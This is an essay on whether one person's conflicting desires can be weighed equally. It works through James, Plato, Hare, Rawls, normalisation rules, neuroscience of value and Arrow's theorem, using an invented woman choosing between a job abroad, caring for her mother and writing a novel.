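# Can an impartial standard weigh all of a person's desires equally? Aggregation in preference-based ethics and in learning human values

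## The proposal that every desire counts

Preference-based theories of ethics hold that what is good for a person depends on what that person wants. A theorist does not have to decide which goals are worth having, because on this view health, money and poetry are good for people to the extent that they want them. But people want things they cannot have together, so the theory needs a rule for combining each person's wants into one verdict. The rule that looks most impartial treats every want alike.

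Helen, an invented person, must choose between a job abroad, a post near her ageing mother, and part-time work that would leave her time to write a novel. The desires that bear on her choice are to advance her career, to care for her mother, and to write the book. A *desire* is an attitude of wanting something to be so. It can be stronger or weaker, and it can conflict with the person's other desires. A *preference* is comparative. Helen prefers the job abroad to the post near her mother if she wants it more. Her *overall preference* is what she prefers after considering every desire that bears on the choice.

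*Strength* is how much a person wants something, on whatever measure is in use. *Weight* is the multiplier that a rule gives to a desire when combining it with others. The two can come apart. Helen may badly want to impress a former colleague, and a rule may still give that desire a weight of zero. An *aggregation rule* takes several desires or rankings and returns one verdict or one overall ranking. The simplest rule for Helen's three desires multiplies and adds:

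V(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + w₃s₃(x)

Here s₁(x) is the score of option x on the first desire, w₁ is the weight of that desire, and the best option is the one with the highest total. Treating all desires equally seems to mean setting the three weights equal, though "equally" is ambiguous.

### James's argument

In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), the American philosopher and psychologist William James argued for letting every desire count. He first imagines a universe of physical and chemical facts with nobody in it. No state of that universe could be better than another, because nothing in it wants anything. Once a single being with feelings exists, goodness becomes possible. In his view, whatever this being feels to be good is good for it, and there is no outside standard by which it could be mistaken.

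James then treats obligation in the same way. He holds that an obligation exists wherever some actual being makes a claim, and nowhere else. People arguing about right and wrong tend to picture a moral order behind a claim that makes it valid, but he thinks this picture adds nothing. To prove that even the slightest demand of the weakest creature ought not to be satisfied, he says, one would have to show that another creature makes a conflicting demand. So any desire is binding "to the extent of its amount", and a small desire creates a small obligation.

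If every demand could be satisfied at once, the best world would satisfy each one as it arose. In the actual world, demands conflict. Most of James's examples at this point are conflicts within one person, such as a man who cannot both spend his money and grow rich, or give his heart to both Amelia and Henrietta. Some goods must be given up, and the philosopher wants to know which. James answers that, since anything demanded is good for that reason, the best act is the one that satisfies as many demands as possible.

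The last step is weaker than the ones before it. Todd Lekan, in *Strenuous Moral Living*, reads James's claims as creating only prima facie obligations, meaning obligations that hold unless something outweighs them, because a duty to satisfy every claim outright would face obvious counterexamples. On that reading, the claims are inputs to deliberation and don't settle its outcome. A rule that compared all the desires and then followed the strongest would also take each into account. James needs the premise that obligations add up to get from "every desire binds a little" to "satisfy as many as possible", and he supplies it with a rhetorical question.

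It is also unclear what James wants to maximise. He speaks of satisfying as many demands as we can, then of the "least sum of dissatisfactions", then of destroying the fewest other ideals. These goals can conflict. If one desperate wish conflicts with two idle ones, counting demands favours the two idle wishes, but minimising total dissatisfaction may well favour the desperate one. Lekan points out that the word "demand" is unclear too. Sometimes James seems to mean a claim that a person could state aloud, and sometimes any desire at all, which would include the desires of animals and small children. Commentators still disagree about which reading is right.

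James himself saw a deeper difficulty. A philosopher who wants to judge between ideals needs an impartial test, and must apply it even to his own dearest ideals. But on James's account, a standard can exist only as somebody's actual demand. The test must therefore be some person's demand, and the philosopher can hardly choose that person without being guided by his own sympathies.

One way out would be to find an ingredient common to all goods, since the amount of it in each would rank them. James thinks happiness is the best candidate but rejects it, because people want many things without aiming at happiness. The only feature he finds in every good is that someone demands it, and he concedes that this yields no accurate scale. He turns instead to history. He treats laws and customs as experiments in fitting demands together, with the complaints of those who lose out revealing the failures,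 and he presumes in favour of convention when demands conflict. This is reasonable advice for a society but offers Helen little help, because she will choose once and has no record of earlier trials to consult. By the end of the essay, James holds that only a divine thinker's ordering of the demands would be finally valid, and he admits that nobody knows what that ordering is.

The philosopher Ruth Anna Putnam, whom Lekan quotes, charged that James had brought in his own ideal of inclusiveness. Lekan replies that inclusiveness is a second-order ideal, used to settle conflicts among first-order ideals such as a religion or a vocation. That description is correct, but it does not answer the charge. James did say at the outset that the philosopher contributes one ideal, that everything should fit into a stable system. But a life in which one desire always overrides the others is also a stable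 system, so preferring an inclusive system is a further choice.

James imagines a universe with one inhabitant, a "moral solitude", where the only possible trouble is conflict among that thinker's own ideals. He feels some of them more strongly and regrets violating them more persistently, so he must order his life around these or stay unhappy. Whatever balance he settles into is right, because nobody else exists to dispute it. Near the end of the essay, James returns to this thinker, whose self of one day makes demands on his self of another. Some of the demands are tyrannical and others are easily put aside. To have peace, he must rank the more imperative goods, which are "cruel to their rivals", above the rest.

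This is far from satisfying as many demands as possible. James writes that nothing avails when weighed against goods that are tyrannically demanded, which sounds like a strict order of priority, in which no quantity of lesser desires would be enough. If so, we can't reconcile the two positions by treating a tyrannical demand as simply a very large one. James, the most generous advocate of counting every desire, therefore does not seem to count one person's desires equally.

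### Plato's democratic man

In Book VIII of the *Republic*, Plato describes, as a warning, a man who treats all his desires as equals. This "democratic man" grows up under a thrifty father who indulges only necessary desires, those that nobody can get rid of or that do a person good to satisfy. In his youth the unnecessary desires take over. If he is lucky, the turmoil passes, he lets back in some of the desires they had driven out, and from then on he keeps all his pleasures "on a footing of equality". He lets whichever desire comes along rule him until he has satisfied it, as if it had been chosen for office by lot. He drinks to flute music, then takes only water and diets. He exercises, idles, dabbles in philosophy, jumps into political debates, and envies soldiers one day and businessmen another. When anyone tells him that some pleasures come from good desires and others from base ones,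 he shakes his head and insists that all deserve equal esteem.

Many scholars have taken Plato's democratic man to be a slave of his appetites. Johnstone (2013), in *Anarchic Souls*, argues that the text does not support this reading, since a man ruled by appetite would hardly diet, train or attempt philosophy. On his reading, desires of every kind rule the democratic man in turn, and satisfying each one is his overriding goal while it rules. According to Johnstone, Plato faults him because his life has no order, he cannot tell better desires from worse, and his tolerance lets the worst ones grow. This last failing eventually produces the tyrannical man, the lowest type in Plato's ranking.

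Plato's charge of disorder does not apply to the formula for Helen. The democratic man gives each desire a turn at full power and never compares one with another. A rule that adds scores compares all of them at once and produces a single verdict, which a person could then follow for years. Taking turns would also serve Helen badly, because her mother is ageing and the job abroad may not stay open. The charge that the democratic man ignores the difference between good and base desires does apply, since a rule with equal weights ignores it too. But Plato can make that charge because he thinks reason can know what is truly good. Someone who holds that the good depends on what people want cannot appeal to such knowledge, and must find the difference among the desires themselves.

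Plato's man also fails to distinguish between including every desire in the weighing and giving every desire the same weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Impartiality* takes a parallel distinction from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, between giving people equal treatment and treating them as equals. A court that jailed every accused person for a year, guilty or innocent, would give them equal treatment but would not treat them as equals, because that requires attention to what each of them has done and can rightly claim.

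The same entry describes an analysis by the philosopher Bernard Gert, on which nobody is impartial without qualification. A person is impartial toward a group in some respect when it makes no difference to her conduct in that respect which members gain or lose. Helen could therefore consistently be impartial about which of her desires she considers and partial about how much weight she gives each one. James's challenge to prove that a demand should go unsatisfied is a good argument for considering every demand, but a much weaker one for weighting them equally. An argument from fairness is also harder to make for desires than for people. A person who loses out is wronged or at least disappointed, whereas a desire has no standing of its own, and only Helen could suffer when it loses out.

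### Why the one-person case matters

Most debate about preference-based ethics concerns conflicts between people. Preference utilitarianism, its best-known form, holds that the right act is the one that best satisfies the combined preferences of everyone affected. The British philosopher R. M. Hare defended this view in *Moral Thinking* (1981) by reducing conflicts between people to conflicts among one person's preferences.

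Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, sets out the steps of Hare's argument. Hare holds that when someone says a person ought to do something, he prescribes the same for every situation of exactly the same kind, including the imaginary one in which he has the other person's place, character and desires. If he fully knows what he would want in that position, he thereby acquires an equally strong preference about what should happen to him there. He then has both of the conflicting preferences himself. In Hare's example, a motorist wants to move someone else's bicycle so that he can park. If the bicycle were his, he would weigh the small nuisance of moving it against the larger nuisance of not parking, and he would move it. Hare sees no reason to treat the two-person case differently.

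Rabinowicz gives an example in which two students are waiting for him at his department. He wants to cycle there in the fine weather, with strength 4, and they want him to drive so that he arrives sooner, with strengths 3 and 2. The students' desires add up to 5, which is more than his 4, so he should take the car.

He also presses an objection, raised earlier by others, that the preferences acquired by imagining oneself as each student concern imaginary situations, so cycling to work today frustrates neither. The three preferences are about three different situations, which leaves no conflict to balance. One repair is to look for a single prescription that can withstand the opposing preference in each situation separately. This works with one student but fails with two, because 4 outweighs 3 and 2 individually and the opposing preferences are never added together. The philosopher Ingmar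 Persson suggested pretending not to know which of the three positions is one's own and treating them as equally likely. The expected result of cycling is then −1/3, which gives the utilitarian answer, but Hare wanted no pretence in his account of moral reasoning.

Rabinowicz also doubts that people take on every preference they imagine having, because knowing that a sadist wants to cause pain does not make anyone wish that they would cause pain if they were a sadist.

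If Hare can reach the one-person case, he resolves it by ordinary balancing. A person with conflicting preferences weighs them against each other and arrives at what he most wants "all in all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Richard Mervyn Hare* calls the resulting view of morality a "universalized prudence", and notes that ideals count simply as preferences, with no moral weight beyond how widespread and intense those preferences are. The method requires the strengths of preferences to be on a common scale. Rabinowicz calls this assumption highly contentious, and Hare more or less takes it for granted.

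Rawls (1999), Hare's most influential opponent on this point, also did not object to balancing desires within one person's life. In *A Theory of Justice*, he argues that utilitarians take the principle of rational choice for one person and apply it to a whole society. They imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as his own, gives each its "appropriate weight" in a single system, and seeks the greatest total satisfaction. Rawls objects that this fuses many people into one: "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." A gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another. But he first grants that each of us is free to balance our own losses against our own gains, and that a person acts properly in seeking his own greatest good when others are not affected.

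So Hare extends the one-person solution to society and Rawls rejects that extension, but in these passages neither asks what the solution is. Rawls's concession is plausible. If Helen gives up the novel for the job abroad, she bears the loss and enjoys the gain herself, and nobody has used her for another's benefit. That makes the trade permissible, but it doesn't settle how much weight her career and the novel should each get. If she sets the weights herself, she may set them to suit a choice she has already made.

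Each score below measures how much she wants an option because of one desire alone, with higher scores meaning she wants it more.

| Desire | A: job abroad | B: post near her mother | C: part-time work and the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Mother | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Novel | 1 | 0 | 4 |

She would choose A if she cared only about her career, B if she cared only about her mother, and C if she cared only about the novel.

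## What counting desires equally could mean

### Four rules

The simplest way to treat Helen's three desires equally is to count each one as a single vote for the option that satisfies it best. An option x then scores V(x), the number of desires that rank it first. Each of her desires favours a different option, so every option scores 1 and the count gives her no way to choose between them.

Voting ignores how strongly she wants things. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe the same fault in the idea that a person's well-being depends on how many of her desires are fulfilled. Suppose someone strongly wants a good job and weakly wants a new bicycle. The job would improve her life more, but either would fulfil one desire. Measuring the percentage of desires fulfilled, instead of the number, has the same problem.

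Adding the raw scores takes strength into account:

V(x) = s₁(x) + s₂(x) + s₃(x)

This is the weighted sum with every weight equal to 1. A scores 11, B scores 10 and C scores 9. One unit of strength counts the same whichever desire it comes from, which fits James's view that a desire creates an obligation in proportion to its size. But the desires do not have equal influence on the total, because the career score changes by 10 between Helen's worst option and her best, the mother score by 6 and the novel score by 4.

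Someone who wants the desires to have equal influence can rescale each row of scores before adding, a step known as *normalisation*. The zero-one rule puts the worst option for each desire at 0 and the best at 1:

nᵢ(x) = (sᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The career row becomes 1, 0.4 and 0 for A, B and C, the mother row becomes 0, 1 and 0.83, and the novel row becomes 0.25, 0 and 1. The totals are 1.25, 1.40 and 1.83, so C wins. This is still a weighted sum of the original scores, with weights of 1/10, 1/6 and 1/4, so a unit of strength behind the novel now counts two and a half times as much as a unit behind the career.

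The zero-one rule fixes the scale by the two ends of each row. Variance normalisation uses the spread of all the scores instead:

zᵢ(x) = (sᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ is the average score in the row, and σᵢ is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which measures how far the scores typically lie from that average. The standard deviations are 4.11 for the career, 2.62 for the mother and 1.70 for the novel, and C again ranks first.

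| Rule | What it treats as equal | A: job abroad | B: post near her mother | C: part-time work and the novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per desire | Each desire's first choice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw strengths | Each unit of strength | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Zero-one | The gap between worst and best option | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| Variance | The spread of scores around their average | −0.49 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

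Both rescaling rules rank the options C, B, A, the reverse of the ranking by raw strength. Helen therefore can't act on the advice to weigh her desires equally until she knows what equal weighing means.

### Equal say

*Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, is the fullest study of these rescaling rules. They mainly consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, and propose a "principle of equal say", under which theories she finds equally credible should have equal influence over her decisions. More speculatively, they suggest that the same methods could combine goods with no common measure. A government faces this problem when it weighs people's welfare against damage to the environment, and Helen's problem has the same form.

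They reject the zero-one rule because of cases like this one. Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. The zero-one rule makes the lie as bad, on the absolutist theory, as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. Her 1% confidence is therefore enough to rule out the lie, and so would 0.000001% be. The absolutist theory sorts nearly all options into two groups, so an everyday choice can span its whole range but only a tiny part of the utilitarian range. An all-or-nothing desire, such as a wish never to break a promise, would have the same advantage over a desire that can be satisfied to many different degrees.

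The economist Amartya Sen, whom Cotton-Barratt and colleagues quote, pointed out that one could just as fairly set each person's worst option at 0 and make the scores add up to 1. Helen's totals are then A 0.91, B 0.83 and C 1.25, so C still wins but A and B change places. Sen took such alternatives to show that the zero-one rule is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some rules are worse than others. They compare a theory on which most options are good and a few are terrible with its mirror image, on which most are bad and a few are wonderful. Equal say seems to require the same scale for both theories, but Sen's rule gives them different ones. Variance normalisation gives them the same scale and also reduces the advantage of two-group theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer it because no other rule they examine does reasonably well on both counts. They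 also derive it from axioms in two different ways.

Any such rule also needs a set of options from which to compute the range or the spread. Suppose Helen hears of a fourth option, D, a remote writers' residency that scores 10 for the novel and 0 for everything else. D widens the range of novel scores, so C's novel score falls from 1 to 0.4 under the zero-one rule. The new totals are A 1.10, B 1.40, C 1.23 and D 1.00. B now wins, though Helen's feelings about A, B and C haven't changed and she isn't going to choose D. Under variance normalisation, the winner also changes from C to B.

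Removing options causes trouble too. With only two options, each desire has one best and one worst, so both rescaling rules become a simple majority vote among the desires. A beats B on Helen's career and novel, B beats C on her career and mother, and C beats A on her mother and novel, so the results form a cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind can produce a cycle when it sets the scale afresh for each decision. They therefore prefer to set the scale once, over all the options a person might ever face, weighting each set of options by how probable it was before she learned anything about the world. They admit that this is hard to use, but are content with a standard of what would be correct, even if nobody could follow it in practice. To apply it, Helen would need to know how much her novel is at stake across all the lives she could have been offered, and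 her desires do not settle which lives to include.

Rescaling also exaggerates weak desires. Suppose Helen has a faint wish for sunshine, which gives A a score of 0.2 and the other options 0. If we add raw scores, this wish adds only 0.2 to A's total. The zero-one rule raises the 0.2 to 1, which brings A's total to 2.25 and makes the job abroad win. Setting the scale over a lifetime of options would reduce this effect only if other decisions made a bigger difference to how much sunshine Helen gets.

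Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, so a theory on which a decision matters little should count for little in that decision. They disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories actually compare. The objection also applies to Helen's desires, because her novel has low scores as a result of her wanting it less, and rescaling removes that information.

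### How many desires does Helen have?

So far Helen has had three desires by stipulation. But "help my mother" could be two desires, one to care for her and one to be near her. These have different objects, since Helen could pay for excellent care from abroad, or live next door and neglect her mother. If each has the full strength of the original, the raw totals become A 11, B 16 and C 14, so B, the post near her mother, wins. B also wins the vote, with two votes to one each for A and C. Under the zero-one rule C still leads, but by 0.27 instead of 0.43, and B would overtake C if the concern for her mother counted as four desires.

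Helen could split the original strength between the two desires, giving half of each score to care and half to nearness. The raw totals then return to 11, 10 and 9. This doesn't work under the rescaling rules, because they stretch each half back to full size. Those rules need a further instruction that the two desires are parts of one concern, and someone has to decide when this is true.

Double counting often happens when a person wants one thing as a means to another. If Helen wants a flat near her mother only so that she can care for her, counting the flat as well gives B extra weight for the same concern. The usual remedy is to count only *intrinsic* desires, those for things that a person wants for their own sake. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, says he was once tempted by this restriction but has begun to doubt it. He imagines a father who very much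 wants to see top marks on his son's report card. Getting his wish is plausibly good for the father, even though he may want the marks only as a means to something else, which he might need some time to identify. If some instrumental desires count in their own right, a rule can't simply exclude them all to avoid double counting.

General desires can overlap with particular ones too. The blog post *desiring each good* (2010) discusses a utilitarian who wants each person he knows to do well. He has never heard of Sally, so only a general desire for people's welfare can cover her. To avoid counting his friend Tom twice, he would have to leave Tom out of that general desire. Tom can be left out because a population's welfare is made up of its members' welfare. It is much less clear what would be left of Helen's desire to be a good daughter after subtracting her desire to care for her mother.

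She might try to list only her most basic desires and build everything else from them. The desire for a career would probably divide into desires for money, interesting work and recognition. Recognition is also part of why she wants to write the novel, so she would have to list it under both or separately. Each of these desires could be divided again. The length of the list therefore depends on how finely she describes her desires, and the idea of a desire doesn't determine where she should stop dividing.

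The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested counting only *global* preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of one. This avoids the problem of splitting, because Helen would compare whole lives. Greaves and Lederman describe a related approach, popular among theorists, that replaces separate desires with a person's all-things-considered preferences and measures the strength of a desire by its object's place in that ordering. Both proposals may be sensible accounts of well-being, but Helen can't use either to decide how to combine her desires, because she must already have combined them to form a preference between whole lives.

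### What strength measures

Each number in Helen's table is supposed to measure how much she wants an option because of one desire. This could mean at least three different quantities, which may give different numbers.

*Motivational force* is how strongly a desire moves a person to act. Heathwood calls desire in this sense "behavioral" and contrasts it with *genuine attraction*, in which a person finds something appealing and looks forward to it with some enthusiasm. He takes an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who imagines longing for a country walk after a morning's work. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance, and Gosling goes to see him with a sinking heart. He would naturally say that he didn't want to visit at all. Yet he was free to go for his walk and chose the visit, so in a sense he also wanted the visit most. Heathwood explains this by distinguishing two senses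 of "want".

Strength works differently for behavioural desire and genuine attraction. Hypothetical choices determine the strength of a behavioural desire. If a person had five options, she most wants the one she would choose, next most wants the one she would choose if the first were unavailable, and so on. Heathwood notes that this suggests behavioural strength gives only a ranking. The strength of a genuine attraction is how much the thing appeals to the person. This could in principle come in amounts, but it is harder to measure because people can act against what appeals to them. Heathwood replies that being easy to measure is no sign that a theory of well-being is true.

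He argues that only genuine attraction matters for well-being. In a case he adapts from Fred Feldman, a woman called Lois visits a museum and overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees and forms a desire not to be eaten by one. Judged by what she would choose or pay, this is among her strongest desires that day, and it is completely fulfilled. But it would be absurd to say that overhearing the remark did her a huge amount of good. Similarly, Warren Quinn describes a man with a bare disposition to turn on any radio that is off, who seems to gain nothing by turning them on.

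This makes a difference in Helen's case. Suppose she would act on her concern for her mother as firmly as the table says, but mostly from duty, so that the options appeal to her only a third as much for her mother's sake. The raw totals become A 11, B 6 and C 5.7, which puts the job abroad far ahead. Or suppose the novel attracts her twice as much as it motivates her to write, because fear of failure keeps her from her desk. Then the totals are A 12, B 10 and C 13, and she should take the part-time work. The zero-one rule gives 1.25, 1.40 and 1.83 in both cases, because multiplying a row by a constant does not change its rescaled scores. The rule therefore cannot reflect the difference that Heathwood thinks decisive.

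Heathwood's distinction rests on examples and ordinary speech. Laboratory work by the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson supports a related distinction, between wanting and liking. They judge what a rat likes from its face, because rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food and starve unless fed, but they still lick their lips at sugar. Extra dopamine makes animals work harder for sugar without any sign that they enjoy it more. Berridge and Robinson explain addiction as wanting that grows while enjoyment stays level or falls. Liking in this sense is pleasure in a thing once one has it, which is not quite the same as being attracted to the prospect of it. But the experiments show that the strength of a desire is a poor guide to how good its object will feel.

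A third measure comes from decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways, numbers called *utilities* can represent them, and she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Suppose Helen thinks only about her career. If B for certain seems exactly as good to her as a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C, then B lies 40% of the way from C to A:

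u(B) = 0.4 × u(A) + 0.6 × u(C)

This gives more than an order, since it also makes the step from C to B two-thirds as large as the step from B to A. Such ratios of differences stay the same if all the utilities are multiplied by a positive number or have a constant added to them, and nothing else about the numbers is fixed. But Greaves and Lederman note that Sen and others deny that these ratios measure ratios of differences in well-being, since the utilities may only describe preferences between gambles.

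Her answers to the same questions about her mother would place C five-sixths of the way from A to B, and her answers about her novel would place A a quarter of the way from B to C. These are the rescaled rows of the zero-one rule. The gambles cannot recover her original table, because her answers do not determine whether the career row runs from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100. If she doubled every score in the mother row, her answers about her mother would stay the same, but the raw totals would be 11, 16 and 14. Splitting the desire in two gave the same totals, because changing a desire's unit has the same effect as changing how often it counts.

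She could link the rows by asking herself whether she would rather move from the worst option to the best for her career or from the worst to the best for her mother. Gambles that mix the two would give a precise exchange rate. But her answers would express an overall preference about her career and her mother, which is what the rule was supposed to produce.

### A common scale in the brain

If Helen's brain already converts all her desires into one quantity, the exchange rate might be a fact about her that nobody has to choose. Many researchers in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains choose between goods, believe that brains do something like this. The usual reason, given in the short overview *Representations of Value in the Brain*, is that consistent choices between different kinds of goods mathematically require a single scale. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher made the best-known case for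 such a "common currency" in a 2012 review of brain-imaging studies.

Sripada (2026) sets out the current evidence in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. In a typical experiment, people consider various goods while a scanner records their brain activity. Activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, rises with the value a person expects from a good. This holds for food, money, attractive faces, consumer goods, social gains and even moral outcomes, and the activity predicts the rates at which people trade some of these against each other. Sripada also makes an argument he calls "How else?". Without a single quantity, he argues, people would have to store a separate trade-off for every pair of goods and update all of them after each new experience, which would be hopelessly complicated.

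Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, tested whether the signal depends on how people learn about their options. Their subjects chose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard described. The front part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the lottery's subjective value in both conditions. A program trained to read value from brain activity in visual trials could also read it in spoken trials, and vice versa. This is good evidence that the signal is not tied to sight or hearing, but weaker evidence for a currency that covers all desires, because a lottery appeals to the same desires whether someone sees it or hears about it.

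Hayden and Niv make the main argument against the idea in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. (The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above the eyes and overlaps with the region in the imaging studies.) They accept that the activity of many neurons rises and falls with value as experimenters estimate it. But they argue that this does not show that any neurons' function is to represent value, and they consider the possibility that none do. Their argument is about how to interpret experiments, and the paper reports no new ones.

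They point out that some algorithms learn which actions to take without estimating what each action is worth. A program that learns rock-paper-scissors this way ends up playing each move a third of the time, and those thirds specify how often to play each move, not its value. There is evidence that brains use similar methods. Sripada replies that such a program still adjusts its tendencies according to the total reward it receives, and that this total is a common currency, though one used during learning that need not be present at the moment of choice. Sripada seems right about the algorithms but concedes a good deal, because a scanner might then find no scale in Helen's head while she is deciding.

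Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that any universal scale exists. They think people compare options in a particular respect that matters at the time, such as teaching ability in a job candidate, and have no higher scale for comparing teaching with research. They cite a finding that the amount people will pay to avoid pain depends strongly on how much money they have available, which would be odd if pain and money had a stable exchange rate. They also explain how a correlation between brain activity and total value could mislead. Someone who decided by whichever attribute varied most between the options would often choose as if she were maximising the total, and her brain activity could correlate with that total even though she never computed it. Defenders of the common currency answer that this shortcut fails for goods of different kinds,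 because comparing the variation in salary with the variation in time spent with one's mother, for example, already requires a common unit.

Interfering with the brain should be more informative than observing it, but the results conflict. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that electrical stimulation has causally linked the values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex to choices. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, researchers switched off the middle part of the region and found no effect on economic choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of damaging or silencing the region as conflicting, and notes that value signals and effects on choice also appear in several other areas.

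The evidence makes it likely that brains put some goods on a shared scale for some choices. Sripada defends only a broad claim with possible exceptions, and the experiments mostly concern snacks, money, faces and lotteries, which are very different from a career and an ageing mother. Even if experiments established a shared scale for all choices, it would measure only one kind of strength. Sripada defines value by its effect on decisions and sets aside its complicated links with pleasure and pain, so the scale would measure how strongly a desire moves Helen to act, which may differ from how strongly its object attracts her. In the learning models he relies on, each basic aim starts with a number for its importance. A common scale built from those numbers could reveal the weights Helen's brain uses, but it could not show that those weights treat her desires equally.

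### Letting each desire bring its own weight

Those who favour adding raw strengths have a good reply to the charge that every set of weights reflects somebody's preferences, which is that strength belongs to the desire itself. If Helen wants a career more than she wants to write, neither she nor a philosopher has to judge that careers are worthier. The rule gives every score a weight of 1 and adds them up. It also supplies what was missing in Plato's democratic man, a difference between desires that comes from the desires themselves and not from independent knowledge of the good. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* reports that most or all theorists of this kind agree that fulfilling a stronger desire does more good, though they agree less about whether it matters how long the person has had it.

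If this defence works, it counts against voting and both forms of rescaling, because they discard information about strength. It would also settle Helen's choice in favour of A. But how plausible it is depends on what strength means. If strength is motivational force, and the common-currency theory is true, the option with the highest total is roughly the one she will choose anyway. The rule would then be useless as advice, and it would justify what the man with the radios does. Genuine attraction is a better guide to what is good for her, but choosing it over motivational force requires an argument about well-being like Heathwood's, which the desires themselves do not supply. Utilities from gambles are precise within each desire but do not show how the desires compare.

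So the defence is right that strength belongs to the desire, but an exchange rate between two desires is not a property of either one. People still make rough comparisons, and readily say that they want a good job more than a bicycle. Walasek and Brown discuss an example from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, in which a pregnant woman must decide whether to treat a dangerous brain infection when the treatment raises her risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. She would accept the treatment at once, and Baron takes this to show that she can weigh the two risks. Walasek and Brown reply that a simple rule of thumb could produce the same choice, but it's hard to believe that the tiny size of the miscarriage risk plays no part in it.

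Rough comparisons are enough when one side is overwhelming, but in Helen's case A leads B by only one point out of eleven. If every score in the mother row were a fifth higher, B would win by 11.2 to 11, and introspection, a brain scan or any number of gambles about her mother alone probably could not rule out an error of that size. Helen can say with more confidence which option best satisfies each desire and which comes second, which leaves her with three rankings to combine.

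## Combining a person's rankings into one

If Helen considered only her career, she would rank the job abroad (A) first, the post near her mother (B) second, and part-time work with time for the novel (C) last. If she considered only her mother, the order would be B, C, A, and if she considered only the novel, it would be C, A, B. A rule that uses only these rankings doesn't need a common scale for the strength of her desires.

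### Majority rule among desires

One way to treat the rankings equally is to compare the options two at a time and follow the majority. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is the same cycle the rescaling rules produced when applied to two options at a time. Whichever option Helen chooses, another ranks above it on two of her three desires. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind among voters.

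Helen prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so when she compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the option she leaves until last always wins. If she starts with A and B, for example, she chooses A and then rejects it for C. She could also lose money. If she holds C, she should be willing to pay a little to swap it for B, pay again to swap B for A, and pay a third time to swap A for C, which leaves her poorer and holding C again. According to *Sources of transitivity* (Muñoz, 2022), this "money pump" is the leading argument in economics and decision theory for requiring preferences to be *transitive*, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

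Helen's rankings can form a cycle even if she never changes her mind. In one of Muñoz's examples, three philosophers have scores for depth, elegance and funniness. Dina has 10, 0 and 1, Ellie has 5, 2 and 0, and Fumi has 0, 1 and 2. Their scores never change, yet Dina beats Ellie on most dimensions, Ellie beats Fumi, and Fumi beats Dina. Muñoz distrusts majority rule as a way to combine values because it ignores how far one option beats another. Raising Dina's depth to ten million would not help her against Fumi. This is a strong objection if Helen can compare the strengths of her different desires. If she can't, she can't use the margins and needs a better way to combine rankings alone.

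### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better than majority rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his requirements as five conditions on a voting rule. For desires, they become:

- Any pattern: the rule gives a result whatever rankings the desires supply.
- Ordering: the result ranks all the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never forms a cycle.
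- Unanimity: if every desire ranks one option above another, so does the result.
- No dictator: no single desire prevails on every pair of options regardless of the others.
- Independence: the result for two options depends only on how the desires rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule for combining two or more rankings of three or more options satisfies all five.

Helen's rankings show how the proof works for a rule that always follows the career and mother rankings where those two agree. Both put B above C, so the overall ranking must too. If it also puts A above C, the rule has followed the career ranking against the other two, since only the career ranking has A above C. If it doesn't, A is level with C or lower, and therefore below B. The rule has then followed the mother ranking against the other two, since only the mother ranking has B above A. Either way, one desire has prevailed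 alone. By independence, it must prevail on that pair whenever each desire ranks the pair as it does here. Applying unanimity and independence to other patterns of rankings extends this to every pair, which makes the desire a dictator. The argument started from two desires that prevail together, but the same reasoning works from all three, which prevail together by unanimity.

So anyone who wants a rule must give up a condition. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) states the theorem for rankings by separate criteria and concludes that in practice an overall preference will lack either transitivity or independence.

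The Borda rule does not satisfy independence. With three options, it awards 2 points to each desire's first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last, so Helen's options tie at 3 points each. Letting other options affect the scores can be defended, because if several options lie between B and A in the ranking for her mother, that is weak evidence that the difference between B and A matters a lot. But the winner then depends on what else is on the list. If the writers' residency, D, is added and tied options share their points, B gets 5 points, A and C get 4.5 each, and D gets 4. Helen would then take B, the post near her mother, because the list includes a residency she does not want.

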